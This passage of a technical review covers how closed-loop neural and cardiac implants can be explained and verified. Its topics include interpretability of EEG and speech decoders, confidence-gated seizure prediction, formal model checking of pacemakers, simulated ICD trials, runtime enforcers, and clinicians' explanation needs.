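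The researchers then trained a readable classifier on the features each model used. On average, it recovered 79.3% of the model's advantage over a classifier trained on random numbers. For example, if the random-number classifier scored 0.50 and the model 0.90, the readable one would score about 0.82. The share ranged from about 99% for detecting depression to 56% for detecting mental stress.

Another technique, the sparse autoencoder, splits a network's internal activity into many units, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope each unit will match a recognisable concept. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) describes a network with a built-in sparse autoencoder that predicts running speed and pupil position from brain recordings.

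These units are easy to misname. In *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, Cao, Li and Zhu (2026) removed the alpha band, a brain rhythm of 8 to 12 cycles a second, from EEG recordings. This changed the units' activity 7.33 times as much as removing an equally wide band at 30 to 34 cycles a second. But alpha waves are also larger, so removing them changes the recording much more, and the ratio alone doesn't show that many units represent alpha waves. When Cao and colleagues made the two changes equal in size, the ratio fell to 1.42, and in 8 of 27 combinations of model, dataset and layer the preference for alpha disappeared. A small preference may be real, but the test recordings came from only 21 people.

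*Mechanistic Interpretability Reveals Shared Causal Subspaces in Brain-to-Speech Decoders* (Maghsoudi, Mishra and Dutta, 2026) is a similar study of speech decoders. It used recordings from one person with electrodes in the brain who spoke, mimed and imagined the same 100 Mandarin sentences. The researchers ran the recording of a mimed sentence through the decoder, but replaced the activity of selected units with their activity for the same sentence spoken aloud. If the decoded speech improved, those units carried useful information from spoken to mimed speech.

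No single unit made much difference, but small groups did, and replacing too many units made the result worse. Many of the same units in the later part of the network helped regardless of which kind of speech the inserted activity came from. An earlier study of the same type of decoder, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* by Maghsoudi and Mishra (2026), found that inserting activity from imagined speech into the decoding of spoken sentences made the result much worse.

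These experiments show how one decoder handles different ways of speaking, but not why it produced a particular word. The technique also needs a recording of the same sentence spoken aloud, which someone who has already lost their speech cannot provide.

### Readable models or explanations added afterwards

Hatherley and colleagues present and respond to the case against using opaque models in high-stakes decisions. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, because a completely faithful one would be identical to the model and make the model unnecessary. Boris Babic and colleagues call post hoc explanations "fool's gold" because they can satisfy users without improving their understanding. In one experiment, people reported similar trust in a system whether its explanations were real or contained no information. Even a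 faithful explanation shows only how a model reached its output, which may still be wrong.

Hatherley and colleagues reply that an approximation can be useful without being exact, as many scientific models are. They add that people rely on human experts' explanations even though these do not always match how the experts reached their judgements. Their best evidence is a study by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looked for lung lesions with the help of an AI system. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system also displayed maps of the areas that had influenced its output, and they became more likely to follow it when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. Hatherley and colleagues accept that in other studies explanations made people working with AI perform worse.

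This evidence applies only partly to implants. A radiologist can compare the map with the X-ray and overrule the system before anyone acts on it, but nobody can overrule a pulse that an implant has already delivered. Post hoc explanations are more likely to help a clinician reviewing stored recordings before changing a setting. Hatherley and colleagues also suggest combining several explanations to reduce the risk of a misleading one. This would not have helped with BIOT in Ma and Wang's tests, because most methods ranked the channels of normal recordings unreliably.

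The case for readable models depends on how accurate they are. Alattal and colleagues prefer a readable model when it performs about as well as an opaque one. In their demonstration, three models predicted heart attacks from 22 facts about each person, such as age and smoking. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, logistic regression, a readable weighted sum, scored 0.90, while a neural network scored 0.80 and a random forest scored 0.96. Complexity therefore does not guarantee accuracy. However, the data were synthetic, and readable models usually work better on a short list of facts than on raw brain signals. The 56% recovered for mental stress suggests how much a readable model can lose. A weighted sum can also become hard to follow, since the 63 EEG features expand to 328 numbers.

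Neither side offers a good reason to choose an opaque model when a readable one works as well. It is therefore reasonable to expect engineers building a detector that triggers stimulation to try a readable model first and publish how it compares with an opaque one. The choice is harder for tasks such as speech decoding, where the most accurate systems use large networks and a readable model would get more of the user's words wrong.

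### How often neurotechnology studies use these methods

Schopp and colleagues' 2026 scoping review included 161 studies of closed-loop neurotechnology published between 2010 and January 2025. Of these, 14 (9%) used an explanation method.

| Method | Studies |
|---|---|
| Feature importance | 6 |
| Shapley values | 4 |
| Feature relevance | 2 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 |
| Generative causal explanation | 1 |

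The review excluded simple threshold algorithms, so it does not cover the rules in most brain stimulators on sale. It included non-invasive devices, such as interfaces that use a cap of electrodes. The 9% therefore describes research on complex algorithms, not implants in use. Some of the 14 studies explained something other than a device's decisions. One predicted complications of surgery for deep brain stimulation from facts such as age and body mass index.

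Hardware is one obstacle. Five studies described limits on an implant's memory, power or computing capacity, four noted that signals must be decoded in real time, and four proposed moving the computation to the cloud.

Explaining an output adds to the computing load because many methods run the model repeatedly. The seizure predictor in *CLSP-REQA* uses 16 channels and takes about 48 milliseconds to process a ten-second recording on a low-power computer. Exact Shapley values for one recording require testing all 2<sup>16</sup> = 65,536 combinations of channels, which would take about 52 minutes at that speed if the computer tested them one after another. Approximate methods test only a sample of the combinations. Occlusion needs 17 runs, which take less than a second. The planned output of *CLSP-REQA* includes Shapley values, but its published example of channel importance uses occlusion.

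### Explaining an action afterwards or changing it in time

An engineer investigating a needless stimulation the following week can wait fifty-two minutes. The engineer can also compare several methods, run randomisation tests and try counterfactuals, as long as someone has kept the input signal and the exact weights.

An adaptive stimulator can change its current in a fraction of a second, and nobody is watching a screen when it does. Only another part of the device could use an explanation in time to change the action, so the explanation has to be a number with a rule for acting on it.

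Speech interfaces allow a little more time. In the earlier example, "My hip hurts" had only 71% of the total score, so the system could have asked the user to confirm the sentence before reading it aloud.

### Confidence scores that hold back stimulation

*CLSP-REQA* proposes such a rule for seizure prediction. One network estimates the probability *p* that a seizure is coming, and a second, smaller one rates the quality *q* of the signal from 0 to 1. The system combines them into a confidence score *c*:

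- If *q* is above 0.8, *c* = *p*.
- If *q* is above 0.5 but no higher than 0.8, *c* = *p* × *q*<sup>1.5</sup>.
- If *q* is 0.5 or lower, *c* = *p* × *q*, up to a maximum of 0.3.

The system recommends immediate intervention if *c* is at least 0.8, an alert between 0.6 and 0.8, and monitoring below that. For a seizure probability of 0.9, the results are:

| Signal quality *q* | Confidence *c* | Recommendation |
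|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 0.90 | Immediate intervention |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | Alert |
| 0.70 | 0.53 | Monitor |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | Monitor |

Anyone can check this rule without understanding either network. A drop in quality from 0.81 to 0.80 is enough to cancel the intervention. The rule also conflicts with the paper's description of its example patient, whose signal quality stays at about 0.5. According to the paper, sustained high predictions can trigger the intervention in that patient, but the formula limits *c* to about 0.35 at that quality, however certain the prediction.

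The quality score, *q*, seems to measure signal quality. It fell when the researchers added six kinds of noise to clean recordings, and it had a correlation of 0.67 with an independent quality index but only 0.04 with the seizure probability. However, an engineer who found that a low *q* had blocked stimulation might still not know why the network had rated the signal so low.

The 0.3 limit on seizure probability prevents confident mistakes on bad signals. Without it, the probability reached 0.995 for at least one recording among the noisiest tenth. With isotonic regression, a standard statistical correction, it still reached 0.815. But the limit also blocks treatment if a real seizure is approaching while the signal is poor.

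A confidence rule cannot make up for a weak predictor. With a cut-off of 0.5, *CLSP-REQA* had a sensitivity of 68.8% and a specificity of 64.9% in patients it had not been trained on. At that specificity, it would wrongly flag about 126 of the 360 ten-second recordings in an hour with no seizure approaching. Requiring a confidence of 0.8 would reduce the false alarms but miss more seizures. The tests used stored scalp recordings from hospitals, not signals from an implant.

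RNS is designed to stimulate hundreds of times a day, so preventing some unnecessary pulses might matter little. A quality score may be more useful in adaptive DBS. When walking added noise to one Berlin patient's signal, the device raised the current. A device that detected the noise could have kept the current steady, although its designers would still have to decide what it should do if the patient walked for an hour.

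## Formal proof, simulation and monitoring of device behaviour

Even a faithful explanation of one output gives little assurance about the next. Testing a device for longer gives more assurance, but ruling out rare failures this way takes an impractically long time.

If a device fails at a constant rate of λ per patient-year, the chance of no failures in *n* patient-years is e<sup>−λ*n*</sup>. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, engineers need this chance to be no more than 5%, so λ*n* must be at least −ln 0.05, or about 3. After *n* patient-years without a failure, the rate is therefore probably below 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that a failure occurs less than once in 10,000 patient-years takes about 30,000 failure-free patient-years, such as 10,000 patients for three years each. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 47,000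 patient-years.

RIGHT, a trial that compared two makers' defibrillators, covered about 2,900 patient-years. If a particular fault had never appeared in it, the trial would have shown only that the fault occurs less than once in about 980 patient-years. This estimate also assumes that the fault rate stays constant. The ACCOLADE pacemakers entered Safety Mode only as their batteries aged, so years of trouble-free use in new devices would have been falsely reassuring. After a firmware update, engineers can no longer be sure that the earlier years count as evidence about the updated device.

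Proof and simulation can cover far more situations than any trial, but they usually apply to a model of the device, which may differ from the device in the patient.

### The pacemaker challenge

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of a system has a stated property in every case the model allows. In 2007 a software laboratory at McMaster University in Canada challenged researchers to apply it to a pacemaker, using Boston Scientific's teaching specification.

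Sharma (2013), in *End to End Verification and Validation with SPIN*, turned the specification into a model for SPIN, a program that explores every state a model can reach. Sharma wrote ten requirements as 18 logical formulas. One requirement was that a sensed beat must cancel the pending pulse in that chamber. The simulated heart could beat normally, miss its ventricular beats, not beat at all, or beat unpredictably.

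Sharma then generated C code from the model with fixed translation rules and argued that the rules preserve the proven properties. This narrows the gap between model and software, but where the model allowed several choices, the code calls a placeholder function that engineers have to write later. The argument also does not cover faults in the chip that runs the code.

### How a computer can check every case

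Timing is central to a pacemaker, so many researchers model it with timed automata. A timed automaton is a diagram of states and transitions with clocks that all run at the same speed. A transition can depend on a clock reading and can reset a clock. *Real-Time Systems Modeling and Analysis* (Kamireddy, 2018) gives the example of a lamp. One press of the switch turns it on dimly. A second press makes it bright if it comes within five seconds and turns it off if it comes later. A pacemaker's response to a heartbeat similarly depends on when the heartbeat occurs.

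A computer can sort the infinitely many values a clock can show into a finite number of groups, because the model compares its clocks only with fixed numbers. If those numbers are 850 and 1,000 milliseconds, a model with a single clock allows the same transitions at 900.2 as at 900.7. With several clocks, the computer must also track which one will reach a whole number first, but the number of groups remains finite. Rajeev Alur and David Dill published this result in 1994.

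A device can have a finite number of possible states and still have too many to search. *Closed-loop Verification of Medical Devices with Model Abstraction and Refinement*, by Jiang, Pajic and colleagues, describes Wiggelinkhuizen's attempt to verify a Vitatron pacemaker using its actual firmware design. The search became unmanageable at high heart rates. Checking only part of the design was feasible, and it quickly found a deadlock, where the software gets stuck. The engineers already knew about this fault, but finding it was a fair test of the method.

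### Proving a limit on the heart rate

Jiang and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania modelled a dual-chamber pacemaker as five timed automata, one for each of its basic timers. They based the model on Boston Scientific's published descriptions and checked it with a program called UPPAAL.

The simplest heart model consists of two points, an atrium and a ventricle, each of which can beat at any moment. The model therefore includes every sequence of beats that a real heart could produce, as well as sequences too erratic for any real heart. A limit that holds for every sequence in the model should also hold for every patient, as long as the modelled pacemaker behaves like the real one.

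One requirement was that two successive ventricular beats, natural or paced, must never be too far apart. In symbols:

A[] (secV ⇒ *t* ≤ *T*<sub>LRI</sub>)

A[] means "at every moment of every possible run". The condition secV is true when the second of two beats has just occurred. The variable *t* is the time since the first beat, and *T*<sub>LRI</sub> is the longest permitted gap between them.

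Suppose the longest gap allowed between ventricular beats is 1,000 milliseconds and the atrioventricular delay is 150. If the heart is silent, the pacemaker paces the atrium 850 milliseconds after the last ventricular beat and the ventricle 150 milliseconds later, at the limit. If the atrium beats by itself at 800 milliseconds, the pacemaker paces the ventricle at 950. The model checker UPPAAL searches for a sequence of beats that would break the limit and returns any it finds as a counterexample.

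The search found none, and it found no way to make the pacemaker pace the ventricle too soon after the previous beat. The team repeated the search for all 8,000 combinations of the timing settings. Testing a real pacemaker for one hour on each combination would take 333 days and would cover only the heartbeats that occurred during the tests.

However, the formula checks the clock only when the second beat arrives, so a pacemaker that stopped permanently would satisfy it. The timers in this model force the next pulse, so the result is probably sound, but a safer formula would check the clock during the wait: A[] (waiting ⇒ *t* ≤ *T*<sub>LRI</sub>).

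### False alarms from a simplified heart

The team also looked for pacemaker-mediated tachycardia, in which the pacemaker responds to its own returning beats. They checked whether the model could pace at its upper rate limit forever, with an atrial signal after every ventricular pulse. UPPAAL found such a run, but it was ambiguous because the atrium in the simplest model can beat at any time, so the pacemaker might have been correctly following a naturally fast atrium.

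To check this, the researchers used a more detailed modelled heart, in which signals take time to travel between the chambers, and prevented the atrium from beating that fast by itself. The same run was still possible, so the model did contain the loop.

The team then added a version of Boston Scientific's remedy. The company's algorithm checks for eight consecutive cycles at the upper limit in which the atrial signal follows the pulse after the same delay, to within 32 milliseconds. It then extends the refractory period to 500 milliseconds for one cycle. UPPAAL cannot store earlier clock readings, so the team's version accepted any delay between 150 and 200 milliseconds, the range in their heart model. With this version, no endless loop remained and both rate limits still held. The proof therefore applies to a simplified algorithm and a limited range of hearts, and would not cover a patient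 whose signal took 250 milliseconds to return.

Another search, which checked whether a fast atrial rhythm could make the pacemaker drive the ventricles too fast, first produced a clear false alarm. In this counterexample, every atrial beat reached the ventricle through the heart's own tissue. That cannot happen at such rates because the atrioventricular node, which connects the chambers, needs time to recover after each signal. When the team added the node to the model, the counterexample disappeared, and UPPAAL then found a realistic one in which the pacemaker paced the ventricle after every atrial beat.

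False alarms occur because a simplified heart model can do things that a real heart cannot. Refining the model removes them, but the proof then holds only for patients whose hearts fit the added assumptions, whereas a proof for the two-point heart holds for any sequence of beats.

Jiang and colleagues judged each counterexample and refined the heart model by hand. *Automated Closed-Loop Model Checking of Implantable Pacemakers using Abstraction Trees* replaces much of this work with a tree of heart models, ranging from one that covers all possible inputs to ones for particular conditions. The software searches the tree for the most specific model that can produce the counterexample, and experts then decide whether the counterexample is realistic.

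### Two faults in a mode-switch rule

Many pacemakers stop following the atrium when it beats too fast. In the Pennsylvania model, a counter goes up after each atrial interval shorter than 350 milliseconds and down after each longer one. When the counter reaches eight, the device waits for eight ventricular beats. If the counter is still above zero, the device switches to a mode that ignores the atrium's rate.

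UPPAAL found two faults. In one, when the device switched back, it timed the next pulse from the latest atrial beat instead of the latest ventricular beat. If the longest permitted gap is 1,000 milliseconds, the atrioventricular delay is 150 milliseconds, and the atrial beat that triggers the switch comes 950 milliseconds after the last ventricular beat, the next pulse comes at 1,100 milliseconds, which is 100 milliseconds too late. A single late beat would probably do little harm, but it breaks a limit the pacemaker had kept before the team added the new rule.

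The other fault could prevent the switch. The pacemaker ignores atrial signals for a short time after each ventricular beat. If the atrium beats every 250 milliseconds and the device misses every third beat, the intervals it measures alternate between 250 and 500 milliseconds. The counter goes up and down and never reaches eight, so the pacemaker continues to drive the ventricles too fast.

Jiang and colleagues stress that the real pacemaker may not have either fault. They had no access to its detailed software, so they could not tell whether the faults came from the maker's software or from their own reconstruction of it. A maker with the firmware could check this quickly, so the method is more useful to manufacturers than to outsiders.

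### A result in principle for defibrillators

Defibrillators are harder to verify because they examine the shape of the electrical signal as well as its timing, so the model must represent voltage as it changes continuously. Kamireddy notes that, even for a fairly simple class of such models, no general procedure can always determine whether the system can reach a given state.

Abbas and colleagues proved that the infinitely many states of their combined heart and defibrillator model fall into a finite number of groups, and that all states in a group behave alike for the property under test. The number is finite because the system always moves at least a minimum distance in one direction, so it cannot return to the same region endlessly. Calculating the groups exactly may be impossible. An approximate calculation still gives a finite model, but with some false alarms.

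The proof depends on a much simplified model of the heart. The model is a flat square grid of cells, and the voltage of a resting cell follows a linear equation. Each run ends when the device classifies the rhythm, usually within about 30 seconds. The proof therefore does not cover what happens after the first shock, when Boston Scientific's devices use different rules. Abbas and colleagues describe their work as theoretical. They showed that such a check is possible but did not verify a defibrillator.

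### Trials on simulated patients

When an exhaustive search is not feasible, researchers can test a device's algorithm on many simulated patients and count the errors. They create the patients by varying a heart model, rebuild the algorithm from published descriptions, and feed it the simulated signals.

The RIGHT trial is an unusually good test of this approach because Rhythm ID unexpectedly did worse than Medtronic's algorithms. *In-silico pre-clinical trials for implantable cardioverter defibrillators* (2016) simulated 19 kinds of abnormal rhythm and also found Rhythm ID worse at telling dangerous rhythms from harmless ones. The result held when the researchers changed how common each rhythm was.

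*Computer Aided Clinical Trials for Implantable Cardiac Devices* (Mangharam, 2018) reports a larger version with 600 simulated hearts for each of 19 conditions, for a total of 11,400 recordings of 50 seconds each. The researchers added heart rates from studies available before RIGHT. The table gives the estimated rates of inappropriate treatment.

| Source of estimate | Rhythm ID | Medtronic | Ratio |
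|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation without published heart rates | 9.99% | 3.88% | 2.6 |
| Simulation with published heart rates | 33.22% | 15.62% | 2.1 |
| As above, with the mix of rhythms seen in RIGHT | 45.6% | 23.11% | 2.0 |
| RIGHT | 62.2% | 45.9% | 1.4 |

The simulations correctly identified the worse device every time, but the estimated rate for Rhythm ID rose more than fourfold as the assumptions about patients changed. The simulations also overstated the relative difference between the devices. The figures for RIGHT appear to be shares of treated episodes, whereas the simulated figures are shares of all recordings, so their levels are not strictly comparable.

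The paper also estimates a hazard ratio of 1.30 and compares it with 1.63 in RIGHT, but 1.63 was RIGHT's ratio for shocks alone. RIGHT's ratio for all inappropriate treatment was 1.34, which is closer to the estimate. However, the simulated rates of 33.22% and 15.62% would imply a ratio of about 2.4 if every episode carried an independent chance of needless treatment, so the match is less impressive than it seems.

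Yang and colleagues gave each simulated patient both devices, which no real trial can do. They drew 68 characteristics of each patient at random and simulated about 17 minutes, shortening the long periods of normal rhythm to save time. The software had access to the true state of the simulated heart, so it could determine whether a treatment was appropriate without a committee of physicians. It added patients until the evidence favoured one device with 95% confidence, which took 582 simulations. That confidence applies to simulated patients, and because their characteristics were drawn independently, some may have had combinations that no real person has.

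These researchers all knew RIGHT's result before they began, so simulation would be more convincing if it predicted the result of a trial that had not yet finished. Even so, a simulation could have shown RIGHT's planners that the advantage they expected might be reversed.

### Simulating treatment as well as detection

The simulated hearts in the 2018 study produced recordings for the device to classify. Testing whether a treatment works also requires a simulated heart that responds to it. Lydon and colleagues built this response into SimICD (2025), which connects their virtual defibrillator to a detailed model of the ventricles. When the device paces, the simulation restarts from the right moment with the pulses included.

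They created four virtual patients from a single heart model based on scans of real people. Two had no heart scars, one had a scar in the left ventricle, and one had a scar in the right. In one patient without a scar, they simulated short bursts of 8 to 10 fast beats, a common and usually harmless rhythm. The device correctly withheld treatment because the bursts were too short.

In the two patients with scars, a signal circled the scar and kept the heart beating too fast. With default settings, one burst of pacing stopped a slower VT in both patients, but a faster VT continued after both permitted rounds of pacing. Lydon and colleagues then lengthened the gap between pulses from 81% to 88% of the interval between heartbeats. If the heart were beating every 340 milliseconds, the gap would increase from about 275 to 299 milliseconds. This change stopped the faster VT in one patient with the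 usual eight pulses, while the other patient needed twelve.

The default settings failed, which agrees with clinical evidence that pacing works less well on faster rhythms. The success of the new settings is weaker evidence, because the researchers adjusted them until they worked and did not test them on other simulated patients. SimICD also does not model the atria, so it cannot test how well the device recognises rhythms that start there. At present it is mainly useful for comparing pacing settings without risk to a patient, and a clinician would need a model of that patient's own scar to rely on the comparison.

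### Connecting a simulated heart to a real device

Outsiders can test the device itself instead of reconstructing its algorithm. According to *Heart-on-a-Chip*, pacemaker software is usually assessed by open-loop testing, in which engineers play a prepared signal into the device and check its response. These tests cannot reveal pacemaker-mediated tachycardia, because the prepared signal does not change when the device paces.

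A heart emulator runs a heart model in real time and responds to each pulse from the pacemaker. The University of Pennsylvania group put its model on a programmable chip. In *Demo abstract*, Sarode, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2012) connected it to a pacemaker and reproduced several dangerous cases that do not arise in open-loop testing, where the heart signal does not respond to the device. The group later tested commercially produced pacemakers, according to *University of Pennsylvania Develops Electrophysiological Heart Model for Real-Time Closed-Loop Testing*, an article by MathWorks, whose software the group used.

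Each response must also be checked for correctness. The PRECISE Center's *Framework for Closed-Loop Testing of Implantable Cardiac Devices* describes a program that does this automatically for any physical pacemaker. The program's designers first verified it formally in UPPAAL.

An emulator tests the real firmware, circuits and settings together, without the maker's source code. It would have revealed the Swiss patient's blocked pulses if the engineers had raised the heart rate above 132 beats a minute, because a simulated heart responds only to pulses that leave the device.

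Tests on a simulated heart are still limited by how closely it matches a real one. Yip, Andalam and colleagues (2016) point out in *Towards the Emulation of the Cardiac Conduction System for Pacemaker Testing* that a physical pacemaker takes a continuous voltage as input, while many heart models produce only a list of beats. If the voltage has the wrong shape, the test cannot show whether the device would sense a real beat at the right time. They developed a more realistic model that also reproduces signals circling through the heart, but tested it in software, not with a physical pacemaker.

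Emulators are also slow, because a pacemaker's timers run at normal speed. If 100 devices ran for a year without a failure, the rule of three would exclude only faults that occur more than about once in 33 device-years. Engineers can use the time better by testing rare and difficult rhythms, but then they cannot calculate how often a fault would occur in ordinary patients.

### Checking a device while it operates

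A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks a device against stated rules during use. It requires no information about how the device reaches its decisions, so it can check secret firmware or a neural network. A monitor only reports violations, while a related component called an enforcer can also block or correct the device's output. In *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers*, Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues (2016) designed enforcers that check both what a device senses and what it does.

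Take the rule that no more than 1,000 milliseconds may pass without a ventricular beat. The component has its own clock, which it restarts at every natural or paced beat, and allows a margin of 20 milliseconds. Suppose the heart beats at 820 milliseconds and the pacemaker's main software then stalls. At 1,840 milliseconds, the clock reads 1,020 and the device has broken the rule. A monitor would store a record and perhaps alert the clinic, but the patient would still have no heartbeat. An enforcer would send a pulse and restart the clock each time it reached 1,020 milliseconds, keeping the heart at about 59 beats a minute until the software recovered.

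The recalled Medtronic pacemakers paused without recording it. A monitor would have recorded the pause, and an enforcer might have ended it after about a second. But either component would have needed its own circuit, because the fault was in the hardware.

An enforcer is much smaller than the device it supervises, so engineers can more easily verify the whole enforcer. *Securing implantable medical devices with runtime enforcement hardware* (2019) describes custom pacemaker hardware for individual patients, intended mainly to stop attacks. The researchers verified the hardware with a model checker and found that it needed very little extra time or power. Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues report similarly low overhead in a prototype that enforces timing rules for implants. More recent work, such as *Runtime Enforcement of CPS against Signal Temporal Logic* (2025), extends enforcement to rules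 about continuous signals. Such rules could suit brain stimulators, whose current rises and falls gradually.

Enforcers can also cause harm, as the runaway protection in the Swiss patient's pacemaker did after corrupted memory lowered its limit. An enforcer therefore has to protect its settings and record each intervention.

Any limit on how long a pacemaker waits before pacing must take account of the patient's programmed settings. Some pacemakers wait longer after a natural beat to give the heart a chance to beat again on its own, a feature called hysteresis. A fixed limit of 1,000 milliseconds would override this feature.

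Shared sensing is a harder problem. If the lead picks up signals from the chest muscles, both the pacemaker and the enforcer may count them as heartbeats. The enforcer would then restart its clock each time and never intervene, even if the heart had stopped. Simple rules also miss some faults. In pacemaker-mediated tachycardia, for example, the pulses come too often for the patient's needs but stay within the programmed rate limits.

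### Detecting without acting

Clinicians can also let an implant detect events without treating them, as RNS teams do after surgery. Sisterson and colleagues left stimulation off while they observed each patient's normal brain activity and adjusted the detector. They turned stimulation on once the team agreed that detection seemed accurate enough, which took 8 to 90 days, with a median of 37.

Silent running tests the real device in the real patient, without a model. A false detection does no harm, and the recordings contain no effects of stimulation. Silent running works well for finding common errors. At this study's average of about 950 detections a day, a device would make some 35,000 in 37 days, although it would keep recordings of only a few. It is less useful for rare faults, because all 12 patients together had only about 1.5 patient-years of silent running, and a fault that never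 appeared in that time could still occur up to twice per patient-year.

A silent trial, in which the algorithm runs without controlling stimulation, cannot show what happens once the device begins to act. Stimulation changes the brain signal, so detectors tuned without it may become less accurate, as the walking decoders in Lausanne did when patients received their usual treatment. Patients also go without stimulation during the trial, which is acceptable for a treatment that takes months to adjust but not for someone who depends on a pacemaker. For such patients, a new algorithm could run silently while the old one continued to pace.

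### What can be proved about a learned controller

Engineers can check a very small learned controller completely. The pacing program that Komp and colleagues trained has at most 256 possible inputs, so a computer could list its action for each. The three-electrode cursor decoder accepts infinitely many inputs, but it computes the cursor's speed as a weighted sum, so engineers can calculate the maximum. If each spike count stays between 20 below and 80 above its resting level, the cursor cannot move right faster than 0.5 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.1 × 80 = 54 centimetres a second.

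For a neural network, a computer can calculate the range of possible values at each layer and pass it on to the next. Take a tiny network with two inputs, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, each between 0 and 1:

*h*<sub>1</sub> = max(0, *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>)

*h*<sub>2</sub> = max(0, *x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>)

*y* = *h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub>

Both *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> can be as high as 1, so this method gives an upper limit of 2 for *y*. But they can never both be above zero, so the true maximum is 1. If the safe limit were 1.5, the method would raise a false alarm because, like the simplified heart, it allows combinations that cannot occur. Engineers can remove the false alarm by checking the cases *x*<sub>1</sub> ≥ *x*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>1</sub> < *x*<sub>2</sub> separately. But a network with *n* such units can have up to 2<sup>*n*</sup>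 cases, so a full check soon becomes impractical.

A larger obstacle is that engineers can only prove a property they can write down. They can specify that a current must stay below 2.5 mA, but they cannot write a formula that separates every seizure from every harmless pattern, which is why they need a learned detector. Proof can therefore show that a learned controller stays within set limits, but not that it recognises the right events.

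A simple way to guarantee such a limit is to put a fixed rule after the controller. If the controller requests a current *u*, the device delivers:

*A* = min(*A*<sub>max</sub>, max(*A*<sub>min</sub>, *u*))

If a rule keeps the current between 1.5 and 2.5 mA, a request for 9 mA produces 2.5 mA and a request for 0 produces 1.5 mA. This can be proved without understanding the network, and the guarantee still holds after retraining if retraining cannot alter the rule. It also depends on the circuit delivering the current that the software commands, which engineers can check by measuring the output.

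A controller that stays within its limits can still produce the wrong output all day. In adaptive DBS, some Berlin patients' current stayed at one end of the range their clinicians had set. A guarantee that the device will stay within its limits is therefore most valuable when every value in the range is tolerable, even if not ideal. Speech interfaces have no comparable range, because "yes" and "no" are both permitted words and the wrong one can do harm.

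## What clinicians and patients can understand and control

Some clinicians who work with brain stimulators also want hard limits on what a device can do. Schopp and colleagues interviewed 20 of these clinicians for a 2025 study, and seven stressed the need for clear safety boundaries, for example so that a device could not cause something dangerous while a patient was driving. Only three asked unprompted for formal explanation tools such as feature rankings or counterfactuals.

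### What twenty clinicians wanted to know

The 13 neurologists, five neurosurgeons and two psychiatrists spoke for 34 minutes on average, mostly by phone or video. The table shows how many raised each point.

| Part of the system | Point raised | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Saw little value in technical details | 9 |
| Algorithm | Accepted that models are opaque but were open to using them | 6 |
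| Data | Wanted charts or summary statistics of the training data | 9 |
| Data | Doubted that training data cover the full range of symptoms | 4 |
| Data | Wanted access to the raw data behind a decision | 3 |
| Output | Had concerns about safety, benefit or clinical relevance | 11 |

These are counts of what people mentioned in conversation, so a clinician who did not bring up raw data might still have wanted it.

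One clinician described a project in which an algorithm's predictions relied on a hormone level. The data scientist liked the result, but the clinician considered it "complete nonsense" because the hormone level only indicated that a patient was taking a medication that doctors gave to very sick patients. Such a model can predict well in one hospital and fail in another that prescribes the medication differently.

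This story supports explanation tools more strongly than the interviews as a whole do. The clinician could object only because someone had identified which inputs mattered and doctors know what a hormone level means. Brain signals are harder to judge. A clinician would have little basis for deciding whether the narrow frequency band used by the San Francisco gait detector was a sensible choice. Schopp and colleagues call this "dual-layer opacity" because neither the input nor the algorithm is easy to interpret.

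The clinicians were also more likely to trust a system whose recommendations matched their own reasoning or "gut feeling". Judging a system this way is risky, because the most useful recommendations are those that correct a doctor's mistake, and these will feel wrong to the doctor.

The sample was small and unusual. Everyone in it had published in the field, and many joined through a colleague's referral. Only two of the 26 women contacted took part. Few validated AI systems of this kind are in routine use, so the clinicians were mostly predicting what they would need. A clinician who has to explain an unexpected burst of stimulation to a patient may want more detail than they predicted.

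### A proposal for more useful explanations

*Clinically Meaningful Explainability for NeuroAI* (Schopp, D'Imperio and colleagues, 2026) proposes that explanations should help clinicians and patients make decisions, even if they leave out much of how the model works. For example, software that recommends initial settings for deep brain stimulation should list the strength and frequency of the pulses, and also show which of the patient's data it used, how similar settings have worked before, what published evidence supports the recommendation and what the risks are.

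The paper outlines a dashboard called NeuroXplain for the Summit RC+S, an investigational brain stimulator made by Medtronic. The dashboard would display the brain signal, the patient's activity and the current settings beside each recommendation. At a routine visit, the clinician would accept or reject the recommendation and could label it "clinically plausible", "unclear" or "irrelevant". If the clinician disagreed, the system would store the input data and the model's parameters so engineers could reproduce the case.

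Nobody has yet shown that the dashboard improves decisions, and the published example uses dummy data. The feedback could also introduce errors into the model's training data. The system would automatically record a match whenever the clinician's choice agreed with its recommendation, and engineers could use these records for retraining. If a busy clinician accepted every recommendation, the records would count them all as correct. A careless user of the speech interface could cause a similar problem.

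### Whether a useful explanation is enough

The paper argues that full technical transparency is often irrelevant to clinicians and can overwhelm them. This is plausible for a short clinic visit. One objection is that someone must still be able to inspect the whole system, because a summary leaves out whatever its designer thought the reader would not need.

A Swiss pacemaker displayed pulses it had blocked. A better-designed dashboard using the same data would have repeated the error. The clinicians found the cause only by looking beyond the display.

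Schopp and colleagues partly accept this objection. They would let technicians see the model's parameters, and say a regulator might need a full audit trail of its performance and training data. The 2025 interview study also concludes that clinicians' needs alone should not determine the legal standard. A summary for clinicians and a record for auditors are compatible if both come from the same stored data. But the proposal leaves open who, independent of the maker, would check that the summary matched what the device did.

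For the Summit RC+S, there may be little need to choose between a summary and a full record. The paper describes the device's detector as a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of eight inputs with a threshold. The eight weights and the threshold would fit on the dashboard. A large neural network would require both a summary for the clinician and a full record that an investigator could use to check the summary.

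### What patients with closed-loop implants report

One clinician in the interview study thought that details of the AI and its training data were irrelevant to 99.9% of patients. The 2026 proposal argues that patients need more explanation than clinicians do, because an opaque device can undermine patients' autonomy and informed consent. The interview study cannot settle how much explanation patients need because it included none, and the studies that do include patients are small.

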